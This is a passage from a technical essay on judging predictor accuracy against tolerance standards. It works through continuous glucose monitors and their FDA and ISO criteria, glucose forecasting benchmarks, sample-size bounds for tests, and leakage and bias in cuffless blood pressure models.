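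| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Adults: readings | Adults: MARD | Children: readings | Children: MARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | 383 | 13.8% | 90 | 26.0% |
| 54–69 | 1,537 | 11.5% | 262 | 13.3% |
| 70–180 | 9,453 | 10.9% | 3,144 | 9.7% |
| 181–250 | 4,093 | 9.3% | 1,360 | 8.9% |
| Above 250 | 3,863 | 7.1% | 916 | 7.4% |
| All | 19,329 | 9.9% | 5,772 | 9.6% |

The sensor's overall MARD was slightly better in children than in adults. But when it showed a child's glucose as below 54 mg/dL, its average error was nearly twice the adult figure, and fewer than half of those readings were within 15 mg/dL of the reference. They were on average 20 mg/dL too low, so they would usually cause a false alarm and some unnecessary sugar, not a missed emergency.

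MARD also depends on whom the manufacturer tests and at what glucose levels. Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues (2024), in *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy*, criticise studies that enrol people with stable diabetes or take most readings in the range where sensors do best. In Dexcom's main trial, staff deliberately raised and lowered the glucose of closely supervised participants aged 13 and over, which produced many more low readings than would occur in ordinary life.

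### How clinicians drew the error zones

An error grid is a chart that plots glucose readings against reference values. Its zones show what would probably happen to a patient who acted on a reading. Clarke and colleagues published the first one in 1987. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes its five zones.

| Zone | Result of acting on the reading | True level | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
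| A | Correct treatment; error within 20% | 250 | 280 |
| B | Larger error, but no wrong treatment | 250 | 310 |
| C | Unnecessary treatment | 100 | 230 |
| D | A low or high level goes unnoticed | 60 | 120 |
| E | The opposite of the right treatment | 60 | 200 |

Parkes and colleagues redrew the zones in 2000 after surveying 100 endocrinologists. They made separate grids for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, as *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains, people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors.

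The developers of a third grid thought that changes in medical practice had made both of these outdated. According to *The surveillance error grid* (2014), they surveyed 206 clinicians about four scenarios, two for each type of diabetes. *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) describes the procedure. Each clinician gave the glucose ranges in which they would take each of five actions, from emergency treatment for a low to emergency treatment for a high. They then rated the risk of taking the action that fitted the reading instead of the one that fitted the true level, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). Averaging 412 responses gave a risk score for each of 337,561 pairs of true and measured levels.

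The result is a loss function like Taguchi's, but its shape comes from doctors' judgement instead of a formula. How well it reflects that judgement depends on how much the doctors agree. If half of them rate an error 0 and half rate it 4, the average is 2, or moderate, which none of them chose.

The surveyed clinicians drew much the same boundaries for both types of diabetes, so Parkes's two separate grids seemed unnecessary. Clinicians inside and outside the United States differed slightly, but the organisers didn't think this justified a grid for each group.

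In *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues worked with 89 experts to smooth the surveillance grid into a simpler version with five straight-edged zones. This newest grid applies to both finger-prick meters and continuous sensors. When they rescored data from 18 meters, 2.6% of readings moved from zone A to zone B, and as many moved from B to A.

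Other patients may need different zones. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* is based on a survey of UK doctors who treat children whose bodies make too much insulin, and it counts levels below 63 as low. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* notes that nobody has drawn a grid for newborns, so the existing grids may not reflect the accuracy newborns need.

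### What the zones add to MARD

The share of readings in zone A adds little information beyond MARD. The developers of the 2024 grid found that, across 31 accuracy studies, each extra percentage point in zone A was associated with a MARD about a third of a point lower. The zones are more useful for counting the rare errors in C, D and E, which MARD averages with all the others.

Many studies instead add zones A and B and call the total clinically acceptable, which makes almost any device look safe. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, the sensors' MARD was 15.3%, about 1.5 times the G6's, but more than 99.2% of readings were in acceptable zones of the Clarke and Parkes grids. In *Continuous interstitial glucose monitoring in diabetic and non-diabetic critically ill patients*, all 160 readings were in A or B on both grids. The surveillance grid was slightly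 less reassuring, with 15% of the same readings at low risk and one reading at moderate risk.

*Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* averages the surveillance grid's risk scores for a learned forecaster. This average has the same weakness as a headline metric, because one error with a score of 4 counts the same as eight errors with a score of 0.5.

### The US rule for continuous sensors

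In 2018, at Dexcom's request, the FDA created a device class for the G6 called the integrated continuous glucose monitor. Devices in this class may send their readings directly to an automated insulin pump. Later sensors in the class must meet the same conditions, which appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The table compares the required shares for adults with the G6's results.

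| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Tolerance | Required share | G6 share | G6 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| 70–180 | 15% | 70% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 70–180 | 40% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole range | 20% | 87% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

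Like the NOS standard, the rule combines a tolerance with a gross-error limit. The main difference is that the lower confidence bound, not just the observed share, must exceed the requirement. In the low range, the G6's observed share was 88.5% and its lower bound was 85.4%, so it passed the 85% requirement by only 0.4 percentage points. The same share from a much smaller trial would have failed.

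The G6 passed every test in the table by less than three points. The FDA wrote the rule for this sensor and doesn't explain how it chose the numbers, so it may well have set them just below what the G6 could achieve. The limits would then reflect the state of the art rather than how much error a patient can safely bear.

The change from mg/dL to percentages also makes the tolerance tighter just above 70 mg/dL. A reading of 69 passes if it is within 15 mg/dL of the true level, but a reading of 71 has to be within 15%, which is only about 11 mg/dL when the true level is near 70. This helps explain why the required share of passing readings is lower in the middle range.

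### Reversals, trends and missed lows

The FDA allows no sensor readings below 70 when the true level is above 180, and none above 180 when the true level is below 70. Either error could lead to the opposite of the right treatment. This limit of zero is easier to meet in a small trial, which has fewer chances to reveal a rare error, although a small trial also makes the confidence bounds harder to meet.

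The FDA groups readings by what the sensor shows, so a reading of 120 at a true level of 60 counts in the middle range, not the low range. This grouping is reasonable, since the user sees only the reading. But the error is not one of the forbidden reversals, and the FDA allows up to 1% of middle-range readings to be off by more than 40%. It counts the same as a reading of 180 at a true level of 125, which is much less dangerous. The decision summary lists 1,180 comparisons from the adult trials in which blood glucose was between 40 and 60. The sensor showed between 81 and 120 in about 15 of them.

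People also act on whether their glucose is rising or falling. A level of 100 mg/dL that is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute will reach 70 in 15 minutes. The rule allows at most 1% of readings to show a rise of more than 1 mg/dL per minute when glucose is actually falling by more than 2, and sets the same limit for the opposite mistake. Like the NOS limit on worst cases, this restricts predictions in the wrong direction. The G6 met the rule, with such reversals in no more than 0.2% of adult readings in any trend category.

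Manufacturers must publish how often their sensor's alerts miss a low, but the rule sets no maximum, so a sensor can meet every numerical limit and still miss many lows. With the alert set at 70, the G6 missed 14% of adults' lows, giving no alert within 15 minutes before or after. With the alert set at 55, for the most dangerous lows, it missed 36%.

The numerical limits apply only to adults. For children, the manufacturer must normally show similar accuracy, and the FDA decides whether it is similar enough. When the G6 read below 70 mg/dL in children, 76.1% of readings were within 15 mg/dL (lower bound 67.5%) and 93.8% were within 40 mg/dL (lower bound 88.8%). Both results would have failed the adult limits by a wide margin, but the FDA still authorised the sensor for everyone aged two and over. The decision is defensible because the children's results were fine at higher levels, and their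 low readings were few and mostly erred towards false alarms. However, it relied on the same sort of discretion as a waiver from the NOS review team.

Even so, Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues call the rule the strictest accuracy standard of any regulator, and in 2024 they counted only six sensors that met it. Torimoto and Okada report in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (2026) that European criteria are still a proposal.

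### Finger-prick meters and ISO 15197

Finger-prick meters have a separate international standard, ISO 15197, whose 2013 version requires 95% of readings to be within 15 mg/dL of the true level when that level is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is higher. The G6 would fail this standard because only about three quarters of its mid-range readings are within 15%, but the FDA allows it to replace finger-prick tests for treatment decisions.

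The tolerance for a single glucose reading can reasonably be looser when another reading will follow in five minutes. A continuous sensor gives up to 288 readings a day, and the FDA advises users to go by the trend and several readings in a row. A finger-prick test is more accurate, but it can detect low glucose only if someone tests at the right moment.

Besides the 95% requirement, ISO 15197 has a criterion based on the Parkes grid, which seems easier to meet. *Accuracy and precision of four main glucometers*, a study from sub-Saharan Africa, found that none of the four meters consistently met the technical limits, though two met the grid criterion.

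Kovatchev and colleagues simulated 3,334 readings from a meter that just met the 95% requirement. About 3.2% fell outside the surveillance grid's no-risk zone. Nearly all of these carried only slight risk, but one reached the "great" risk zone. The researchers suggest that a meter with 3.2% or more of its readings at risk is not accurate enough, and that regulators should look carefully at any reading in the top risk zones. The check on top-zone readings is a useful gross-error limit, but the 3.2% threshold only converts the ISO pass mark into the grid's terms, so it can't be used to judge whether the pass mark itself is safe.

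### Forecasts and their reference values

The FDA's rule covers devices that measure glucose. It sets no limits for programs that predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Three forecasting studies from 2026 each chose their own measures instead of testing against an official acceptance standard.

Reference values in forecasting studies are also less certain than those in the sensor trials, because researchers usually compare a forecast with a later sensor reading, not a blood test. If a forecast has a MARD of 10.8% against a sensor, and the sensor has a MARD of 9.9% against blood, the forecast would be off by about √(10.8² + 9.9²) ≈ 15% against blood if the two errors were unrelated. Some of the lows counted as real events in children's records may also be sensor errors, because the G6 often read too low in children.

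*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods on records from people with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. The records come from 13 public datasets combined in *MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). GluForecast, a neural network that uses past glucose, insulin and carbohydrates, did best overall. The table uses the 2024 grid to compare its 30-minute forecasts with two simple baselines. Persistence repeats the last reading, and extrapolation continues the trend of the last 15 minutes in a straight line.

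| | RMSE (mg/dL) | MARD | Zone A | Zones C–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 20.0 | 10.8% | 87.7% | 0.53% |
| Persistence | 26.3 | 13.8% | 80.8% | 1.37% |
| Extrapolation | 30.6 | 15.5% | 77.0% | 2.59% |

All four measures give the same order. But extrapolation, the worst method overall, had the lowest RMSE of all eight when glucose ended up in the lowest range.

This doesn't prove that extrapolation gives the best warning of lows. It continues every fall in a straight line, so it probably predicts many lows that never happen, and a test limited to real lows doesn't count these false alarms. Most of the learned models minimise squared error, which favours forecasts near the average outcome, like the 42 cm forecast for the cold front, so their glucose forecasts tend to be too high when a real low occurs. To judge a warning system fairly, an evaluator has to count both missed lows and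 false alarms.

Jeffries and colleagues say their benchmark isn't designed to test whether a forecaster is safe to deploy. They also found that every method was markedly less accurate for people under 20.

### Three measures, three different winners

Namazi and Shakeri counted missed lows and false alarms. They used records from four trials of automated insulin delivery: DCLP3 (114 people aged 14 to 71), DCLP5 (100 children aged 6 to 13), PEDAP (99 children aged 2 to 5) and IOBP2 (330 people aged 6 to 79). They kept about a fifth of the patients in each trial for testing. They compared persistence with a classical statistical model (ARIMAX) and several learned models, including a recurrent neural network (GRU), two transformers and a simple linear model (DLinear). The learned models also included Glimmer*, a neural network they trained with a penalty designed for glucose.

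For the warning test, a low began when three readings in a row were below 70. A forecaster raised an alarm if any prediction for the next hour fell below a cutoff. The researchers tuned this cutoff for each model on separate patients to give about two false alarms a day. The last column below shows recall, the share of lows for which the alarm came at least 15 minutes ahead. The results are for IOBP2, with 60-minute forecasts and the Parkes grid.

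| | RMSE (mg/dL) | Zones C–E | Warning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 24.1 | 1.31% | 79.3% |
| Glimmer* | 27.9 | 1.06% | 79.0% |
| DLinear | 26.4 | 1.33% | 85.5% |
| Persistence | 31.2 | 1.78% | 66.5% |

GRU has the lowest RMSE, Glimmer* has the fewest dangerous errors and DLinear gives the most warnings. A developer who chose by RMSE would reject Glimmer*, which makes about 3.1 dangerous forecasts a day against GRU's 3.8. The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak, because the confidence intervals for the two models' shares of dangerous errors overlap, and in DCLP5 Glimmer* made more dangerous errors than GRU. A developer who chose by either RMSE or error zones would also reject DLinear, which is the best at warning of lows.

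Error-zone analysis can miss this because it scores each forecast separately. Most forecasts cover ordinary hours, when almost any method's forecasts fall in zones A and B. Repeating the last reading for an hour kept 98.2% of forecasts in those zones in IOBP2 and 99.0% in DCLP3.

High scores for zones A and B are therefore weak evidence of safety. The forecaster in *SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) places 98.2% of its 30-minute predictions in zones A and B of the Clarke grid and 99.3% in those of the Parkes grid. With its alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of the cases without a low, it detected only 73.5% of lows. At that rate, about 14 forecasts a day would also trigger false alarms, though many of these would merge into a single alarm.

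### Lows that follow an insulin dose

Recall was also lower than the overall figures for lows that began soon after a large insulin dose. Insulin pumps deliver a steady background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) to cover meals or correct high glucose. A second bolus taken while the first is still working can push glucose too low. Namazi and Shakeri found that recall, averaged over eight trained forecasters and the four trials, was 49.5% for lows starting within half an hour after a bolus and 67.6% for other lows.

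Average recall was lower for lows after a bolus than for other lows in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, though in 13 of them the difference could have been chance. DCLP3 had only 32 lows after a bolus. On average, the gap was widest in the two trials that enrolled only children, DCLP5 and PEDAP. In PEDAP, Glimmer* gave timely warning of 22.9% of lows after a bolus and 53.1% of other lows. Its overall recall there was 48.2%, so it would have met a criterion that required warning of 45% of all lows.

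Warning time matters because a pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already in the body, and eaten sugar takes time to raise blood glucose. The minimum warning time depends on who has to respond. An adult with juice at hand needs less notice than a parent asleep in another room.

### Forecasts that get the effect of insulin backwards

Unlike a captain acting on a tide forecast, a person with diabetes who acts on a glucose forecast changes their glucose. A program that helps choose insulin doses therefore has to predict what would happen under each dose, including doses the patient would not normally take.

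Namazi and Shakeri tested this with a simulator of adults with type 1 diabetes. They trained the forecasters on simulated patients whose insulin came from a commercial control program, Control-IQ. For new patients, they then ran the same episode several times with the same meals but different insulin, and compared the simulated change in glucose with the change that each model predicted:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = g_{\text{changed}} - g_{\text{original}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{pred}} = \hat g_{\text{changed}} - \hat g_{\text{original}}$$

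where *g* is the simulated glucose and *ĝ* the forecast. If extra insulin lowers glucose from 180 to 140, the true change is −40. A model that predicts 175 without the extra insulin and 190 with it gives +15, which is in the wrong direction, even though its forecast for the original plan was only 5 mg/dL out.

When basal insulin changed, ARIMAX and five neural networks predicted the wrong direction for its effect on glucose four hours later in more than 90% of cases. DLinear can't use insulin data, so it always predicts no effect, yet its error in the size of the effect was the smallest of any model's.

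The likely cause is the control program, which gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the training records, more basal insulin was therefore followed by higher glucose (a correlation of +0.45). When the researchers changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93. A model that learns the misleading pattern can still forecast well while the control program keeps running as before, but a dosing program that relied on the model might reduce insulin to treat high glucose.

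The models did better with boluses, but predicting the right direction wasn't enough to choose a good dose. ARIMAX got the direction right in 85.7% of cases but chose the best dose from 14 options in only 6.25% of episodes. Glimmer* did so in 31.25%. A single option, chosen with hindsight and applied every time, would have been best in 47.5%. The test was somewhat unfair to the forecasters because it defined the best dose using knowledge of future meals. It also didn't count lows more than four hours later, which may favour large doses.

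Isaac and Patel found a similar problem in records from real patients. Their model predicted that insulin would at first raise glucose and that larger doses would then lower it. They warn against reading this as insulin's real effect, since only about a third of the doses were separate corrections that could show it. Missing records may add to the difficulty. Wolff and colleagues explain that a zero in MetaboNet's insulin column can mean either that the patient took none or that nobody recorded the dose.

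No limit on RMSE, MARD or predictions in dangerous zones would reliably catch this fault in ordinary records, because the misleading pattern is in both the training data and the test data. A dosing aid needs to be tested on data in which someone changes the insulin independently of the glucose level. Doing this to many patients would be dangerous, so most of the testing has to be done in simulators, which have their own errors.

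## Showing by test that the allowed share is met, with cuffless blood pressure as the case

A test covers only a sample of the cases a predictor will handle, so the share of errors outside tolerance may be lower in the test than in service. The rule for glucose monitors allows for this by applying its limits to a confidence bound. That bound depends on how many independent cases the test contains, which can be far fewer than the rows in the data file. For example, developers of cuffless blood pressure devices often test them on hundreds of thousands of readings from a few hundred people.

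### The smallest test that can show a limit is met

Suppose a port wants evidence that fewer than 10% of a forecast's errors exceed 15 cm. It checks *n* independent forecasts and finds every error within the tolerance. If the true share outside tolerance is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 10%, 29 clean cases in a row would happen only 4.7% of the time, and a higher *p* would make them rarer still. The port can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 10%. With 28 cases the chance is 5.2%, which is just too high. For any other limit, the smallest clean test is

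$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a quick approximation is to divide 3 by the limit. The table gives the exact numbers, along with the larger tests needed if one or two errors fall outside the tolerance.

| Share to rule out | No errors outside | One outside | Two outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

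The figure of 59 comes from the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who worked out in the 1940s how to set limits on a quantity without knowing the shape of its distribution. If the largest of 59 independent errors is 13 cm, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all the predictor's errors are no larger than 13 cm. Engineers call this a 95/95 tolerance limit, and reactor safety analysts rely on it.

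Wilks's result doesn't limit the size of the remaining 5% of errors. Predictor B, the invented forecast that is 50 cm too low 2.9% of the time, has an 18% chance of producing none of those failures in 59 cases. The 95/95 limit would then be a few centimetres, which would be correct because 97.1% of B's errors are small. To show that errors beyond 30 cm make up less than 1% of the total, the port would need 299 cases without such an error.

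### When some errors fall outside the tolerance

Most tests contain a few failures. The evaluator then looks for the largest true share that could still plausibly have produced so few. With *x* failures in *n* cases, the exact binomial bound is the value *p*ᵤ that solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p_u^{\,k}\,(1-p_u)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *x* failures or fewer. One failure in 59 cases, rather than none, raises the bound from 5% to 7.8%. Five failures in 100 give a bound of 10.2%, so a forecast with an observed share of 5% would narrowly fail to meet a 10% limit. A forecast with four failures in 100 would meet it.

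Good predictors often fail small tests. A predictor whose true share outside tolerance is 5%, half the allowed share, has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 cases without a failure. With 300 cases and the exact bound, it would pass more than nine times in ten. A developer who is confident in a model therefore has good reason to pay for a larger test.

The number of cases and the number of attempts both have to be fixed in advance. A predictor exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can repeat the test with new cases until it passes, that chance rises to about 14% over three attempts.

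### Why a year of hourly forecasts counts as 225 cases

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but a forecast that is badly wrong at one hour will probably be wrong at the next too.

To measure this, mark each hour 1 if the error is outside the tolerance and 0 if it isn't, and calculate the correlation between each hour's mark and the next. Call it ρ, and suppose that it fades steadily, to ρ² after two hours, ρ³ after three and so on. The observed share then varies from test to test as if the test had only

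$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.95, a year of 8,760 hourly forecasts counts as 8,760 × 0.05/1.95, or about 225. If none of them is outside the tolerance, the upper bound on the true share is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/225} \approx 1.3\%$$

Treating the hours as independent would have given 0.03%. So a full year without an error beyond 30 cm might not be enough to show that the 1% limit in the NOS standard is met.

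The formula is approximate, and rather cautious for a record with no failures. A correlation of 0.95 is roughly what large errors would produce if they came in spells averaging 20 hours. If the spells began at random, a year with no failures would give a bound of about 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit but some twenty times the naive figure. An evaluator who has seen no failures also can't calculate their correlation, and must estimate it from another gauge or from smaller errors. Neither formula helps if the year contained no unusual event, such as the 2010 eddy at Port Isabel.

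### Blood pressure without a cuff

Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Systolic pressure is the peak as the heart beats, and diastolic pressure is the minimum between beats. The usual instrument is an inflatable cuff on the upper arm, which gives a reading only when it inflates. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace the cuff with a sensor that people can wear all day.

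The sensor, already present in most smartwatches, uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and records how the volume of blood changes with each heartbeat. A learned model estimates the pressure from the shape of the pulse, sometimes combined with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But PPG doesn't measure pressure, and stiff arteries, cold fingers or a loose strap can all change the recorded pulse while the pressure stays the same.

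A reliable device would be very useful. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had high blood pressure in 2024, and only about one in five had it under control.

### Two ways to grade a blood pressure monitor

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, long required cuff monitors to have a mean error within 5 mmHg of zero and an SD of errors no more than 8 mmHg, in a test of at least 85 people. The British Hypertension Society instead graded monitors by the share of errors within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg. To earn a grade, a monitor had to reach that grade's minimum for all three shares, and anything below C was a D. The lower half of the table gives the shares that Gaussian errors would produce.

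| | Within 5 mmHg | Within 10 mmHg | Within 15 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Grade B | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Grade C | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Mean error 5, SD 8 | 39% | 70% | 89% |
| Mean error 0, SD 8 | 47% | 79% | 94% |
| Mean error 0, SD 6.95 | 53% | 85% | 97% |

A monitor at the edge of the American limits would be off by more than 5 mmHg on most readings and would fall narrowly into the lowest British grade. This is because the limits allow a mean error of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg at the same time, so the two kinds of error can add up.

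*Beyond the Cuff*, a 2026 review, explains that the international standard ISO 81060-2 has since replaced both schemes for cuff monitors. It keeps the limits of 5 and 8 for individual readings and adds a second, tighter limit on the SD. The second limit comes from an explicit aim, agreed in 2018, that a monitor's error should have at least an 85% probability of being within 10 mmHg.

The second limit follows from that aim if the errors are Gaussian. When they average zero, 85% of them lie within 1.439 SDs of zero, so the largest acceptable SD is

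$$\frac{10}{1.439} \approx 6.95 \text{ mmHg}$$

If the mean error isn't zero, more of the errors on one side exceed 10 mmHg, so the SD has to be smaller to compensate. At a mean error of 5 mmHg, the SD can be at most about 4.8 mmHg. The standard applies this limit to the SD of people's average errors, each taken over three readings.

This is an improvement because it starts from a tolerance and an allowed share. But the standard estimates the share from the mean and SD of the errors instead of by counting, and it sets no limit on gross errors. A monitor whose errors had an SD of 4 mmHg on 98% of its readings, and which read 40 mmHg too high on the other 2%, would have an overall SD of 6.9 mmHg and pass both limits.

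There is also no confidence bound. An SD of 6.95 mmHg measured on 85 people is compatible with a true SD of about 8, which would put only 79% of errors within 10 mmHg. Showing by count, with 95% confidence, that at least 85% of errors are within 10 mmHg would require that no more than seven of the 85 people have a larger error. A monitor that just met the standard would have about 13 such people on average.

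### The same people in training and testing

Learned models are prone to leakage, a problem that cuff monitors don't have. Researchers usually cut long recordings into segments of a few seconds, which gives a large dataset from relatively few people. If they then split the segments at random into training and test sets, most people end up in both, and the model can learn to recognise a person's pulse and output that person's usual pressure.

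González, Hsieh and Chen (2023) measured the effect in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*. They expressed each model's MAE as a percentage of the MAE from always predicting the average pressure in the training data. In the two datasets with many consecutive segments per person, models tested on new people scored about 92% to 98%, barely better than always predicting the average. When segments from the same people were in both the training and test data, the figure fell below 60% in some cases.

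*Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation from Six Wearable Sensor Modalities in Multi-Motion-State Scenarios* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 66 recordings from 22 people who sat, walked and ran. Every ten-second segment of a recording got the same label, the cuff reading taken at the end. The researchers divided the segments at random into training, validation and test sets. A network could therefore do very well in this test by recognising which recording a segment came from and returning that recording's label.

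The reported MAE was 3.60 mmHg for systolic pressure, with 73.6% of errors within 5 mmHg and 99.7% within 15 mmHg. These results meet the British standard for grade A, and the mean and SD of the errors were also within the American limits. Some of the accuracy may be genuine, but this test can't show how much. Even if the model had been tested on 22 people who weren't in its training data, and every error had been within the tolerance, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 12.7% of people would have errors outside it.

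Sometimes the leakage is found only after publication. In *PPG2ABP*, Ibtehaz and colleagues (2022) reported that their network met the American limits for diastolic pressure "quite convincingly", but not for systolic. According to Potail and colleagues, a later inspection of the published code found that it randomly assigned overlapping ten-second windows to the training and test sets.

Some researchers defend the overlap as a form of calibration, since the owner of a watch could take a few cuff readings when setting it up. This is a fair argument, but overlap can give a model far more data about each person than a watch owner will have. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on recordings of surgical patients, with and without overlap. With overlap, each patient contributed an average of 324 ten-second training segments,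 or 54 minutes of readings from a tube in an artery.

For the version with overlap, the study also tested a baseline that ignored the pulse and predicted each patient's own median pressure. Its systolic MAE was 10.7 mmHg, compared with 14.9 for a single constant for everybody and 8.0 for the best network. So knowing the patient's usual pressure was enough to get about 60% of the best network's advantage over the single constant. For diastolic pressure, most of the models did worse than the patient's median.

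On new patients, the best systolic mean absolute error was about 12.4 mmHg, and at most 26% of errors were within 5 mmHg. The British Hypertension Society's grade C requires 40%.

### Many segments and few people

Keeping people apart removes the leakage but doesn't make the segments independent. The test on new surgical patients had 57,600 segments, 400 from each of 144 people. If the model is badly wrong on one segment, it is likely to be wrong on the same patient's other segments too. With *m* segments per person and a correlation ρ between the failures of any two segments from one person, the effective number of cases is

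$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

If ρ were 0.5, the 57,600 segments would count as about 287 cases. Recording each patient for ten times as long would add only one more, because the count cannot exceed the number of people divided by ρ. Adding patients would help far more, which is why standards for monitors specify a number of people. Potail and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report the number of people as well as segments in each part of the split.

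### A constant prediction that passes

A criterion should at least reject a device that ignores its sensor. Kaetheeswaran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion*, tested a network on Google Pixel Watch recordings from 40 people. In each of 40 rounds, they trained it on 39 people and tested it on the one left out. They also tested two constant predictions, the average pressure of the people in the training set and a fixed 120/80. The table gives the results for systolic pressure, in mmHg.

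| | MAE | Mean error | Reported SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 9.13 | 0.06 | 5.60 |
| Average of the training set | 15.14 | 0.67 | 5.48 |
| Always 120 | 14.33 | −2.79 | 5.48 |

By these figures, all three are within the limits of 5 and 8, but the network still got a British grade D, with only 32.6% of its errors within 5 mmHg. A watch that always displayed 120 would also meet the limits.

The explanation is in the SD column. The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, and it is tied to the other two figures by

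$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{mean error})^2 + \text{SD}^2$$

For the network, this gives an RMSE of 5.6 mmHg, which is impossible with an MAE of 9.13. So the SDs can't have been calculated over all the errors together. Most likely the researchers calculated an SD within each person and then averaged over people. This would also explain why the two constants have exactly the same SD, since each person's pressure varied by the same amount whichever constant was subtracted. Averaging this way removes the differences between people, which are the hardest part of the problem. Over all the errors, the network's SD must be at least 9.1 mmHg, which would fail the limit of 8.

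The network cut the MAE by about 40% compared with predicting the training average, so it had learned something useful. But the mean and SD are a safe criterion only if everyone calculates them over the same set of errors. A count of errors within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg is much harder to get wrong.

### High pressures hidden in the total

Public datasets contain far more normal readings than high ones, so a model can do well overall by predicting something close to normal for everybody. Its predictions will then be too low for the people who most need treatment.

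A hypothetical device is tested on readings of which 90% are normal and 10% are high. Its errors average +1 mmHg on the normal readings and −14 mmHg on the high ones, with an SD of 5 mmHg in both groups. Over all readings, the mean error is −0.5 mmHg and the SD is 6.7 mmHg, so the device passes both limits of the international standard. About 88% of all readings are within 10 mmHg of the true value, but only 21% of the high readings are. Someone with a true systolic pressure of 150 mmHg would typically see 136, below the 140 that many doctors use to diagnose high blood pressure.

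Standards for cuff monitors guard against this by requiring minimum numbers of high and low readings. If 20% of the readings were high instead of 10%, the same device would have an SD of 7.8. It would still meet the limit of 8 but would fail the second, tighter limit. These minimums help, but a separate limit for each pressure range would be more direct.

Learned models behave rather like the imagined device. *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2025) describes networks trained on PulseDB, a collection of more than five million segments from hospital patients, and tested on two sets of new patients. One set had a typical mix of pressures, and the other, modelled on the AAMI's requirements, had many more extreme values. One network's MAE was 14.0 mmHg for systolic pressure and 8.5 for diastolic on the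 typical set, and 19.4 and 14.0 on the extreme set. Most models had mean errors within 5 mmHg of zero on ordinary test sets, but on the extreme sets their estimates were typically more than 10 mmHg too low on average.

An overall result can also hide poor accuracy for a particular group of people. In the Pixel Watch study, the diastolic MAE was 14.0 mmHg for obese participants and 6.9 mmHg for the others. Only five participants were obese, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a device could fail completely for such a small group without much effect on its overall result. Tests of cuff monitors can have a similar weakness for people with large arms. *Validation of the ABPMpro ambulatory blood pressure monitor in the general population* reports that a cuff monitor met the international standard, but that only 7.9% of participants had arms over 39 cm around, when a recent amendment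 required 20%. The paper rightly concludes that the monitor was not validated for that group.

### Other hospitals and daily life

A model that works on new patients from the same hospital may still fail elsewhere. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff tested their PulseDB networks on the four datasets from González and colleagues' benchmark. The table compares the best network's systolic MAE, in mmHg, with the benchmark results.

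| Dataset | Constant (dataset's own average) | Best model trained on the same dataset | Best network trained on PulseDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care) | 17.6 | 15.6 | 16.3 |
| UCI (intensive care) | 17.6 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| BCG (mostly healthy people) | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| PPG-BP (people with heart and related diseases) | 16.4 | 13.1 | 18.7 |

On two of the four datasets, the imported network did worse than a constant, though the constant was based on the dataset's average pressure, which a newly installed device wouldn't have. The last column also makes the errors look smaller than they would be in practice, because it shows the best of nine training sets for each dataset, chosen with hindsight. Some of the other training sets gave errors above 40 mmHg. Errors tended to be larger where the range of pressures differed more from the training data.

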